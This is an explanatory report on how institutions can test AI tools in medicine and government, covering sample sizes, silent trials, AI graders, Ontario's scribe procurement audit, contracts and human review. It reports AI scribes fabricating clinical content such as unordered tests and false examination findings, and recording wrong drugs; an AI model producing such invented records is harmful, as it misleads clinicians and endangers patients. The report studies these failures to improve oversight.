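The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free cases, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

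These case counts are minimums. One error raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the institution would need about 475 cases to show a rate below 1%. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 cases, so an institution that plans for exactly 300 will reject many tools whose true error rate is below 1%.

The cases also have to be of the right kind. Only non-cases can measure a false positive rate, and only real cases can measure sensitivity. With 200 real cases, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points:

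1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042

If 1% of cases are positive, a hospital must review about 20,000 to find 200 positives. Emory's 17 facilities recorded 457 incidental lung clots in two years, so the system would need more than ten months to collect 200, and an average facility would need about 15 years. A hospital can speed this up by adding known positive cases from its archive, but it then has to calculate the positive predictive value using its actual prevalence.

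Many published tests are too small, according to Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients whose predicted risk was below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0 to 30% depending on the sample. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases, or 200 of each to check calibration in detail. Riley and colleagues treat these numbers as a starting point and provide free software to calculate the sample size for a particular model and setting.

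These numbers apply to each group separately. A university that wants to show a false positive rate below 1% for second-language writers needs at least 300 clean essays by those writers.

### Why the lower bound should meet the limit

A test result is an estimate, so a tool that falls short of a limit can still pass by luck. The invented limit of 20% missed cases used earlier for the sepsis alert means a sensitivity of at least 80%. A tool with a true sensitivity of 78% would score 80% or more in over a quarter of tests with 200 sepsis cases each. The institution can guard against this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval, not just the measured sensitivity, to reach 80%.

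The simplest interval adds and subtracts a margin like the one above. It breaks down near 0% and 100%: for a tool with no errors the margin is zero, as if the test had proved the tool perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate under which the observed result would not be too surprising. If a tool gets a share p̂ of n cases right, the lower bound is:

(p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

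Here z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. At Mass General Brigham, the sensitivity of 82.4% came from 5,832 sepsis encounters, so the lower bound is 81.6% and the tool passes. If the tool caught 165 of 200 sepsis cases at a smaller hospital, its sensitivity would be nearly the same, at 82.5%, but the lower bound would be 77.7% and it would fail. It would need to catch 170 to pass. To pass with a sensitivity of 82.4%, the hospital would need about 750 sepsis cases, or some 25,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham's prevalence. For an error rate, the same rule requires the upper bound to stay below the ceiling.

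The drawback is that good tools will sometimes fail the test. A tool with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass a 200-case test only about half the time. The institution can then collect more cases, which is better than letting patients bear the risk of a small sample.

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built this rule into a test for AI agents that question a patient, order tests and propose a diagnosis. Doctors would skip reviewing the half of cases with the strongest evidence only if the one-sided Wilson lower bound for the agent's accuracy in those cases reached 95%. If it fell short, the agent would repeat each consultation five times and look for a consensus. If that also failed, doctors would review every case.

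The researchers simulated this procedure on several sets of past or benchmark cases, 1,605 in total. They split each set 200 times into cases for setting up the test and cases for checking the outcome. On a set of patients with acute abdominal pain, the agent was right in 96.7% of the accepted cases, above the target. Yet with a single consultation, it passed in only 17.5% of the splits, because each split had about 150 accepted cases, and 145 right out of 150 has a lower bound of 93.3%. The agent usually passed when the consultations were repeated. On a set covering many specialties, no version of the agent passed even with the target lowered to 90%, and every case went to a doctor.

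Across all the sets, the procedure approved an agent that then missed the target in at most 3.5% of splits. When the researchers relaxed the confidence level from 95% to about 84%, that figure reached 22.5% on one set of liver cancer records. They also found that choosing the cutoff that let the agent handle the most cases made it miss the target much more often on new cases, so an institution should set the cutoff on one batch of cases and test it on another. The procedure has not yet been tested on live patients. One of the two lead authors works for Mindray, a medical device company.

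### What past cases can hide

A model tested on past records can score well by picking up what staff already suspected. For example, when a doctor suspects sepsis, they order tests, and those orders enter the record before the diagnosis does.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that an early version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The updated model needs its own test. A hospital that wants an alert to warn staff of sepsis they have not noticed should separately report the results for predictions made before any sign that staff were planning treatment.

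Records can also make data look available sooner than it was. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) point out in *STEP* that some models depend on information that does not exist until after the tool has to produce its answer. Running the tool on live cases exposes this problem immediately.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but the people who make decisions do not see its output. This tests the whole system, including the connections that deliver data to the model, without putting anyone at risk from its mistakes.

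In 2020, a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto revealed a serious fault in a model that researchers there had built. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images, but in the trial of 523 kidneys its AUROC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, so checking only for missed cases would not have revealed the fault.

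The model did worse on the new patients mainly because of the image file format. It had learned from JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. The team had first suspected that the new patients were younger and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for this barely helped. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model. Because they had used the first set of images to make the repair, they ran a second silent trial on 711 other kidneys, where sensitivity was 97% and specificity 54%.

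Silent trials also show how often a tool produces no answer. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that six Canadian sites have installed to run imaging models, with a silent stage before clinicians see any results. Its usage figures come only from the Montreal Heart Institute, where heart models completed 515 of 607 jobs over about six weeks in 2026. The other 92 failed because the system had selected studies without the type of image the models needed. An audit of other models waiting on the platform, done before any silent trial, found missing files and a label that listed the wrong kind of scan.

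The same method works outside medicine. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will become homeless. Its predictions could help officials decide who gets rental assistance. In September 2022 the model produced a list of 100 people, while officials kept choosing recipients as usual. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 15% to 31%. Officials' usual process also gave rental assistance to twelve people on the list. If the money kept some of them housed, the model's predictions about them may have been right but would appear as errors in the results.

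A silent trial should run until it has enough cases for the sample size calculation and has covered ordinary changes in staff and season. A children's hospital in London ran one for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Someone also has to check the output against what was really wrong with each patient. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the output against a correct answer established on site, and there were no formal guidelines for running silent trials.

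### Testing without access to the model

Most institutions cannot inspect a vendor's model or its training data, but they can control the tool's inputs and record its outputs. One useful test is to change an input in a way that should not affect the output. *RISED* (2026) proposes measuring how often a tool's output flips when the same clinical facts are coded differently, as could happen at another hospital or after an update to the records software. This test needs no reference standard, because if two descriptions of the same patient produce opposite answers, at least one answer is wrong.

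An institution can also make inputs gradually worse to find out where a tool stops working. Soliman designed his lung-nodule test for community hospitals, which often lack specialist physicists and standard scanning procedures. To run it, a hospital needs only scans with known settings, not data from the scanner's manufacturer. The model lost sensitivity with thicker slices at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem. Reviewing the scans one by one also revealed a case in which the model was highly confident about nodules in the wrong places.

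For generative tools, the simplest test is to submit the same input several times and compare the outputs. This test cannot show why a tool fails, and a tool that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass it. The tester should also record the date and software version, because the vendor may change the model later.

### Grading generated text

To test an AI scribe or summarizer, an institution compares its text with the recording or document it came from. Two experts can independently grade each output against written rules, and a third can settle disagreements. This is slow, so developers increasingly use AI graders, language models that score another model's output against the same rules.

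Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that AI graders tend to favor long answers and text from their own model. They recommend using a grader from a different model family and insist on checking it against expert ratings.

To check an AI grader, experts should grade a random sample of the same outputs without seeing the AI's grades. Seeing those grades may have swayed the clinicians in Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes. The sample has to include outputs that the AI passed, because experts who look only at the errors it reported will never find the ones it missed. Overall agreement is misleading when errors are rare, as accuracy is for rare conditions, because a grader that passed every note could still score well.

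It is better to treat the grader as another tool with a sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 10% of notes contain an error, and the grader catches 80% of those notes but wrongly faults 5% of the good ones. It will report an error rate of 12.5%. An institution that knows the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can correct for this:

True error rate = (reported rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 10%

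An institution can also check the grader with little effort by deleting an allergy or changing a dose in notes that experts have approved, then counting how many of these planted errors the grader finds.

A grader that works on one task may not work on another. Qiu and colleagues used a small AI model to judge whether the agent's diagnoses matched the correct ones, then repeated the grading with a different model. The two agreed on 99.5% of the common acute cases, but on only 86% to 90% of the cases drawn from many specialties. Agreement between two AI models is also weaker evidence than agreement with experts, since both models could make the same mistake.

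### A pilot of AI asylum summaries

In a limited pilot, a small group uses the tool on real cases while a comparison group works as before. This can show whether staff work faster, make different decisions or ignore the tool, which a silent trial can't. How much a tool helps can depend on who uses it. With help from one of the Montreal heart models, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6%, and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%.

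In 2024, the UK Home Office piloted a language model that summarizes asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases in two decision-making units, with up to 60 staff using the summaries and 15 working without them. Specialists read every summary before staff could use it and removed from the pilot the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete.

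Staff with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than staff without them. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results for both groups. Only 26 users answered a survey, and about six of them (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries.

The comparison of decision quality has a serious gap because it covers only decisions made after specialists had removed the faulty summaries. It does not measure what happens when a caseworker receives one. The Home Office could have tested this safely by giving staff faulty summaries of closed cases and counting how many errors they caught.

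Open Rights Group, a campaign organization, objects in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that omissions could affect case outcomes unpredictably, and asks how errors are distributed across nationalities and languages. The pilot could not show this. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. Even if a nationality had 30 summaries and none was faulty, its true fault rate could be nearly 10%.

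The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it closely afterwards. On 20 April 2026, a minister repeated the 9% figure in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, and said the tool was not yet in operation (Norris, 2026). It went live a week later. When an MP asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, the minister replied that staff must read all the evidence and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. The minister did not mention specialists checking summaries before use, and said the approach to evaluation and feedback was still "being set out".

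Instead of going live with a tool that misses the limit, an institution could keep the specialist check until a corrected version meets the limit, restrict the tool to the kinds of case it handles well, repair the tool and test it again on new cases, or reject it. The Home Office's evaluation does not mention a limit on faulty summaries set before the pilot, so outsiders cannot tell whether a 9% rate of faulty summaries was a pass.

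### Who actually tests?

In 2023, 61% of US hospitals using predictive models checked them for accuracy and 44% checked them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to run these checks.

Federal figures for 2024 are much higher, but they include hospitals that tested only some of their models. By that count, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI checked accuracy and 74% checked bias. The share that tested all or most of their models was 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% in 2023. The Minnesota figures are so close to those for 2023 that they probably also count hospitals that tested all or most of their models, which would make the real improvement about 10 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. All these numbers come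 from hospitals' own answers to an American Hospital Association survey, in which a hospital that ran 50 cases and one that ran a six-month silent trial could both report testing.

UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that 92% of health systems evaluate outside vendors' AI before using it, by methods ranging from formal protocols to informal trials, but only 44% have a dedicated testing environment. UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, produced the survey with KLAS Research and uses the announcement to promote Ahavi, its own AI testing platform, so it has an interest in showing that other health systems lack a place to test AI. The survey also covered only a little over two dozen leaders. If there were 25, the true share with a dedicated testing environment could be anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

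### Can a small institution afford this?

Small institutions can reasonably say that they can't do all of this. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he knew of no US health system that could do the validation AI needs. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* also quotes a medical officer at Sanford Health, which has 48 medical centers and its own analytics team. He called the work incredibly resource-intensive and hardly sustainable for smaller systems.

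Shared testing could reduce the cost. In 2024, the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, was planning a network of independent "assurance labs" to test models for hospitals. Institutions can also share software. Campanella and colleagues have published the code for a system that runs silent trials of AI for pathology slides, and three institutions have used it to test the same lung cancer model. Each still had to build and check connections to its own data. PACS-AI is also free, but every site needs its own network setup and expensive graphics processors.

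Hospitals could also pool their cases. Five similar hospitals with 40 real cases each would together have the 200 needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 4 points. But the pooled figure could hide a failure at one of them. A hospital where the tool found 36 of 40 cases would know only that the tool's sensitivity there was probably between 77% and 96%.

Rejecting a bad tool takes far fewer cases than approving a good one. Suppose a vendor claims a specificity of 95% and a clinic runs the tool on 20 patients without the condition. If the claim is true, five or more false alarms would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so that result would be a strong reason to reject the tool. A clinic could run this test in an afternoon. If the tool passes, the clinic still lacks evidence that the error rate is low, so it should use the tool only where mistakes do little harm, or rely on a larger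 test at a similar institution.

Shared testing cannot fully replace the local check. An outside lab testing the kidney model on its own JPEG images would probably have missed the fault in Toronto. Testing the model on twenty of the hospital's new images would have been enough to show that it was flagging everyone.

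## How should purchasing rules and contracts deal with errors?

Purchasing rules should disqualify any tool that exceeds the buyer's error limit, however well it does on everything else. When the Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors in 2025, a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The contract should keep the error limit in force when the vendor changes the software.

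### How Ontario tested its AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition to create a list of approved AI scribe vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy. It consulted health officials and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the process. Vendors first declared that their products met basic requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Those that did went on to a scored stage, where each received the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then compared the scribes' notes with the recordings.

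All 20 approved products made at least one kind of error. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen (85%) missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six (30%) did so in both, so the omission rate depends on how omissions are counted. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarizes a talk by the auditor, reports only the 30% figure.

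These figures are shares of products, not of notes, so the 12 out of 20 doesn't mean that scribes got the drug wrong 60% of the time. All the products processed the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could account for many of the 12. Two consultations are also far too few to justify approving a product. A product that wrote two perfect notes could still make errors in up to 78% of its notes, using the same 95% bound as for other error-free tests.

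The vendors ran the recordings themselves and submitted the results. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor pointed out that they could have processed each recording several times. If a product makes a mistake in 40% of its notes and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts will be clean 94% of the time. The auditor did not report that any vendor had done this. A live demonstration would have ruled it out. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, a later national program that funded scribes for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians did include live demonstrations.

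### When were the tests run?

The tests probably took place in 2024, so they do not describe the versions doctors use now. The auditor gives no date, but the tests came before the list took effect, which Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* shows was on 27 April 2025. An Edmonton emergency physician quoted in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) says the tests took place in 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. According to the C.D. Howe summary, the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, but that may be the period the auditor examined rather than the date of the tests.

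Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objected mainly that the results were old. He said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that errors by scribes from 2024 were "not news" and that every serious user expects a clinician to check the notes. He is right that nobody should quote the 12 out of 20 as a current error rate. But newer scribes still make mistakes, as Fox and colleagues' tests showed. A Toronto geriatrician told Glauser that his scribe had recorded a patient who had two drinks a week as not drinking at all. The age of the tests also doesn't affect the auditor's criticism of how Ontario scored them.

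### What the points rewarded

Vendors needed 371 of 530 points, or 70%, to get on the list. The table combines some of the auditor's categories.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share (rounded) | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for controlling bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
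| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats, languages and related features | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score. A vendor with no points for accuracy could pass with 139 points to spare, and one with no points for accuracy, security or bias could still score 407 points. But a vendor with no presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else to pass.

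In a weighted total, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. If the pass mark is a share T of all the points, a zero on one criterion guarantees failure only when that criterion's weight is greater than 1 − T. With a pass mark of 70%, accuracy would need a weight above 30%. Ontario could have raised accuracy's weight from 4% to 25% and still approved a product that scored zero on accuracy.

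The alternative is a separate pass mark for each criterion that protects patients. Here are two invented products scored with Ontario's weights:

| | Maximum | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 150 | 60 |
| Privacy, security and contract | 276 | 220 | 230 |
| Features, ease of use and price | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 2 | 19 |
| Total | 530 | 432 | 369 |

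On the weighted total, Ontario would approve product A, which gets almost everything wrong, and reject product B for falling two points short. If the province instead required at least 70% for accuracy and at least 70% for privacy, security and contract, and dropped the pass mark for the total, product A would fail on accuracy and product B would be approved. A government can still favor local companies by using the points to choose among products that pass.

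A strict pass mark needs a much larger test than two recordings, and it can leave a buyer with few products to choose from. A rule against recording the wrong drug would have removed 12 of Ontario's 20 products, and a rule against any error would have removed them all. Falk warns that without formal approval, doctors will turn to consumer tools that nobody oversees. Ontario could have reduced that risk by approving a shorter list and letting the other vendors try again with new recordings.

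### Supply Ontario's reply

The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases but refused to increase the weights, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave these matters enough weight.

The argument has some force, because a vendor had to meet the mandatory requirements before it could earn any points. But vendors met them by declaring that they did, and a declaration that a scribe writes comprehensive notes is weak evidence when 17 of 20 scribes then left out key details. Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation to set minimum scores, which is the more useful of the two because only a minimum score can stop an inaccurate product from passing. However, it said in its reply that the new minimums will emphasize security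 and privacy, and it did not mention accuracy.

Supply Ontario (2026) had invited more vendors to apply that January, four months before the audit came out. It excluded vendors already on the list, so it did not retest the first 20 in that round. The list now has 29 vendors.

### Doctors' review and the absence of reported harm

Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, responded to the audit by saying that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors arose in testing rather than in real use, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). But tests are meant to find errors before patients are exposed to them, and Ontario approved the products despite the errors. The auditor did not describe any retest before doctors began using the products.

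OntarioMD told doctors to check every note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Doctors who do check may still miss errors. Unless someone has measured how many errors doctors catch, a buyer could excuse any error rate by planning to rely on their checks.

Giancola and Vescera report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news* that a spokesperson for the health minister said about 5,000 Ontario physicians were using AI scribes, with no known reports of patient harm. If scribes were often causing obvious, serious harm, somebody would probably have reported it by now. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against harm that is rare or slow to appear, because doctors will correct a wrong drug they notice and can't report one they miss.

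Scribes also have benefits. Crawford said they save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week. In an evaluation of the national program, roughly 90% of clinicians found their scribe valuable and about three-quarters reported saving time. These benefits are good reasons for a province to buy scribes, but they don't justify approving the least accurate ones, because a more accurate scribe would save time too.

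### Claims that nobody checked

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto doctors who use scribes, argue that Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' own statements matters more than the errors the audit found. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside security report or certificate, and five submitted no assessment of privacy risks and security threats. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents, and the rules let a vendor give a later date for supplying them.

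A basic check of vendors' claims would have taken little effort. Giancola and Vescera looked into two doctors who gave testimonials on one approved vendor's website and found that neither was registered to practice anywhere in Canada. The vendor did not answer their questions.

Many public buyers ask vendors to complete a standard disclosure form. The GovAI Coalition publishes one called the AI FactSheet, on which a vendor describes its tool's training and test data, performance figures and the conditions in which the tool works well or badly. A completed form gives the buyer claims to test and makes products easier to compare. It also makes it harder for the vendor to later deny promising a particular level of accuracy, especially if the contract includes the form.

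Disclosure does little good if the buyer ignores it, as another case in the Ontario audit shows. The province was buying a service that checks people's identity online by matching their faces. The vendor supplied a 2022 test report that described its group of 214 people as "too small" and not diverse enough. A 2023 test of the service's defenses against fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. Ontario's rules required testing on representative data, but the ministry did not challenge either report, and at the time of the audit it had no plan for better testing. The ministry has since told the Auditor General of Ontario that it is introducing the service in phases, with more diverse testers and an in-person alternative, but the Auditor General has not yet verified this.

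### Writing an error rate into the contract

A tool that passes the purchasing test can still get worse a month later, so the buyer can include its performance requirements in the contract, along with the method for measuring errors. If the contract doesn't specify the method, a vendor could meet a 2% error limit by reporting the percentage of sentences with errors instead of the percentage of notes, or by leaving out recordings with background noise.

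Vendors resist paying for errors because they control only some of the causes. An AI scribe, for example, will do worse with a cheap microphone in a noisy clinic. The buyer and vendor can settle most of this before signing by agreeing on the equipment, the kinds of consultation, the grading rules and who applies them.

The two sides also need to agree on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a contract says that no more than 2% of notes may contain a wrong drug or dose, and the clinic checks 300 random notes. The clinic could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2% if it found at most one error, or above 2% if it found eleven or more. Two to ten errors would be inconclusive, and a tool with a true rate of exactly 2% would produce a result in that range about 94% of the time. The contract could require a larger sample in such cases and say who pays for it.

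### Updates, outside tests and logs

If a vendor gives notice before changing a model, the buyer can avoid relying on evidence about a version it no longer has. The Emory researchers, for example, could not confirm that they had tested the cleared version of the lung-clot tool. A useful clause would require the vendor to give perhaps 30 days' notice, repeat the agreed test on the new version and let the buyer keep the old one until it has seen the results. Vendors object that running two versions is expensive. They also object that security fixes can't wait, but the clause could allow urgent fixes with notice immediately afterwards. A vendor may also depend on another company's language model and have little control over when that company changes or withdraws it, so buyers have reason to ask whose model the product uses.

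If buyers have the right to test a product and publish the results, other buyers can learn about its failures. The Ontario audit does not identify which vendors' products made which errors, so a doctor choosing from the list can't use it to avoid the 12 products that recorded the wrong drug. Vendors fear that a badly designed test will cost them sales, or that competitors will quote it against them. Letting vendors see the results first and publish a reply is reasonable, but a vendor that can veto publication will probably allow only good results to appear.

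Access to logs lets a buyer work out what went wrong. For a scribe, the relevant logs are the recording, the draft note, the doctor's edits and the model version. Vendors may resist because logs cost money to store, can reveal how a product works and can become evidence against them in court. Privacy is a better reason to limit logs. Supply Ontario asks vendors to keep long-term logs for auditing, but it also says that a scribe should delete its notes once the doctor has reviewed them and uploaded the final version. Deletion protects patients if someone breaks into the vendor's systems, but it may also destroy the draft, which is the only record of what the scribe got wrong. A clinic could keep a small random sample of recordings and drafts on its own systems for a few months, with patients' consent.

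Ontario also requires scribes to warn the doctor if part of a conversation was not fully processed. This is a good protection against omissions caused by problems such as a lost connection, but it won't help when the scribe transcribes the whole conversation and then leaves the patient's depression out of the summary.

### Remedies and hold-harmless clauses

An error limit has little effect if missing it costs the vendor nothing. Common remedies in software contracts are a discount on the next bill, free repairs by a fixed date and a refund. Vendors prefer the discount because the amount is small and predictable. They usually cap their total payments, often at about a year's fees. If a clinic pays $1,000 a year for an AI scribe and a wrong drug in a note leads to a $200,000 claim, a vendor with such a cap would pay at most about $1,000.

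In a hold-harmless clause, one side promises not to hold the other responsible for certain losses. Such clauses often come with an indemnity, a promise to pay those losses if a third party sues. An AI scribe vendor, for example, might ask a clinic to accept responsibility for every error in its notes on the grounds that a doctor reviews them all. The clause does not normally stop an injured patient from suing the vendor, but it can make the clinic pay the damages. It also gives the vendor less reason to prevent errors, even though only the vendor can fix the software.

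Vendors can fairly argue for some protection from liability. They can't see whether a doctor read the note, and unlimited liability for a cheap product could drive small companies out of the market. A more balanced clause would make each side responsible for what it controls. For example, the vendor would be responsible for a fault in an update it did not announce, and the clinic would be responsible for using the scribe in a language the vendor had excluded.

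Public bodies limit their own responsibility too. The website terms of Canada Health Infoway, the organization behind the national scribe program, put all the risk of choosing and using a scribe on the user. If the vendor's contract also had a broad hold-harmless clause, the doctor would bear nearly all the risk, despite having had no part in testing the product.

### Suspension and exit

A buyer needs to be able to stop using a tool before proving that the vendor broke the contract. In the example of 300 notes, six errors would not justify a refund, but if all six were wrong drugs, they might well justify switching the scribe off while someone investigates. A contract can therefore set a lower threshold for suspension than for compensation. Vendors worry that customers will use suspension to get out of a deal they regret, so a vendor may ask for a written reason, a deadline for the investigation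 and continued payment if the tool is found to meet the error limit.

Without exit terms, an institution may keep a failing tool because leaving would mean losing its records or interrupting its work. Vendors benefit when leaving is difficult. Supply Ontario requires that doctors who stop using an AI scribe can still access their data and move smoothly to another provider. Its arrangement with vendors runs for three years with an optional fourth, which is a long time in a market where products change this quickly.

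### Who can get these terms?

Most contracts for AI tools are confidential, so it is hard to know how common these terms are. Supply Ontario's public outline of its requirements covers logs, warnings about missing text, access to data after a customer leaves and a ban on using patient information to train models for other customers. It does not mention a maximum error rate, notice before a model changes or a right to publish test results, although the contracts themselves may contain more. Supply Ontario says that since the audit it has included a yearly outside security report in all its current scribe contracts, but these reports cover how a vendor protects data and do not measure how often its notes are wrong.

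The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, in April 2025. Under the memo, agencies should test products before choosing one, where practicable, and write contracts that allow continued testing and monitoring. Contracts should also require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features and should make it possible to switch vendors. Vendors of high-impact AI, which the government defines as tools whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, must help agencies meet extra risk-management rules. The memo sets no maximum error rate, so each agency has to choose its own and get the vendor to accept it.

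A single clinic has little chance of negotiating these terms, but a large buyer has more power than Ontario used. Supply Ontario gave 53 points to vendors that accepted its standard contract unchanged and deducted points for every change they requested. Approved vendors averaged 47 out of 53, so most must have accepted nearly all of it. If the contract had included an error limit and notice of model changes, some vendors would probably have given up points to remove them, but many might have accepted them.

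## Does human review catch the errors?

Human review catches some AI errors, but reviewers in several experiments missed more than half of them, and reviewers can also make correct outputs wrong. It is still common to defend an imperfect tool by saying that a person checks every output, as Ontario's procurement minister did for AI scribes and the Home Office does for police face matches. The strength of that defense depends on the share of errors the person catches, which institutions that rely on it seldom report.

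### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Suppose a tool gets a share e of its outputs wrong. Reviewers catch and correct a share d of those errors, but they also wrongly change a share f of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

Remaining error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

| Tool's error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
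| 10% | 80% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 1.2% |

Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This requires e·d > (1 − e)·f, where e is the tool's error rate, d is the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers wrongly change 1% of its correct outputs, they must catch more than 99% of its errors for review to reduce the total. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they introduce.

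If a hospital knows only that its tool is wrong 10% of the time and that a doctor reads every output, it can't tell which of the first three rows it is in. Its claim of human review means very little until it has measured d. Counting how often doctors edit the output doesn't help much, because a low edit rate could mean either a good tool or inattentive doctors.

### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is a human reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious they looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review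 of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results in the middle two columns below. The last column applies the formula to those results, with e at 30%.

| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

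Without review, the pretend AI would have had an error rate of 30%. Review by the most experienced radiologists barely lowered that rate, and review by the others raised it. These figures don't transfer directly to a working hospital, because a real product should be wrong much less often, and radiologists who had used it for months would know more about its weaknesses.

Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice raised the chance (probably the odds) of an accurate decision tenfold. Wrong advice made the professionals much less accurate than they were without help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial that found language models can also mislead doctors.

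People also miss errors when they edit AI-written text. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Doctors checking an AI scribe's note have the advantage of having been at the visit, but they may be checking it hours and several patients later, and a missing symptom is harder to notice than a wrong one.

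### Are officials and experts any better?

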